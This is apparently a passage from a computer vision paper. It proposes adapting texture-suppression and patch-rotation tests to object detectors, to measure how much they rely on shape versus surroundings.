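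Researchers could also adapt the suppression tests of Burgert and colleagues to detectors. Smoothing away texture leaves objects in place, so mAP, $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ and CSR would keep their usual meaning. Shuffling pieces of the whole image would not work, because it scatters an object and leaves no correct box. Burgert and colleagues also describe rotating each piece in place, which disrupts outlines but keeps every part of the object roughly where it was. Researchers could rotate pieces only inside the boxes to measure reliance on shape, and then only outside them to measure reliance on surroundings, using the same kind of change for both.
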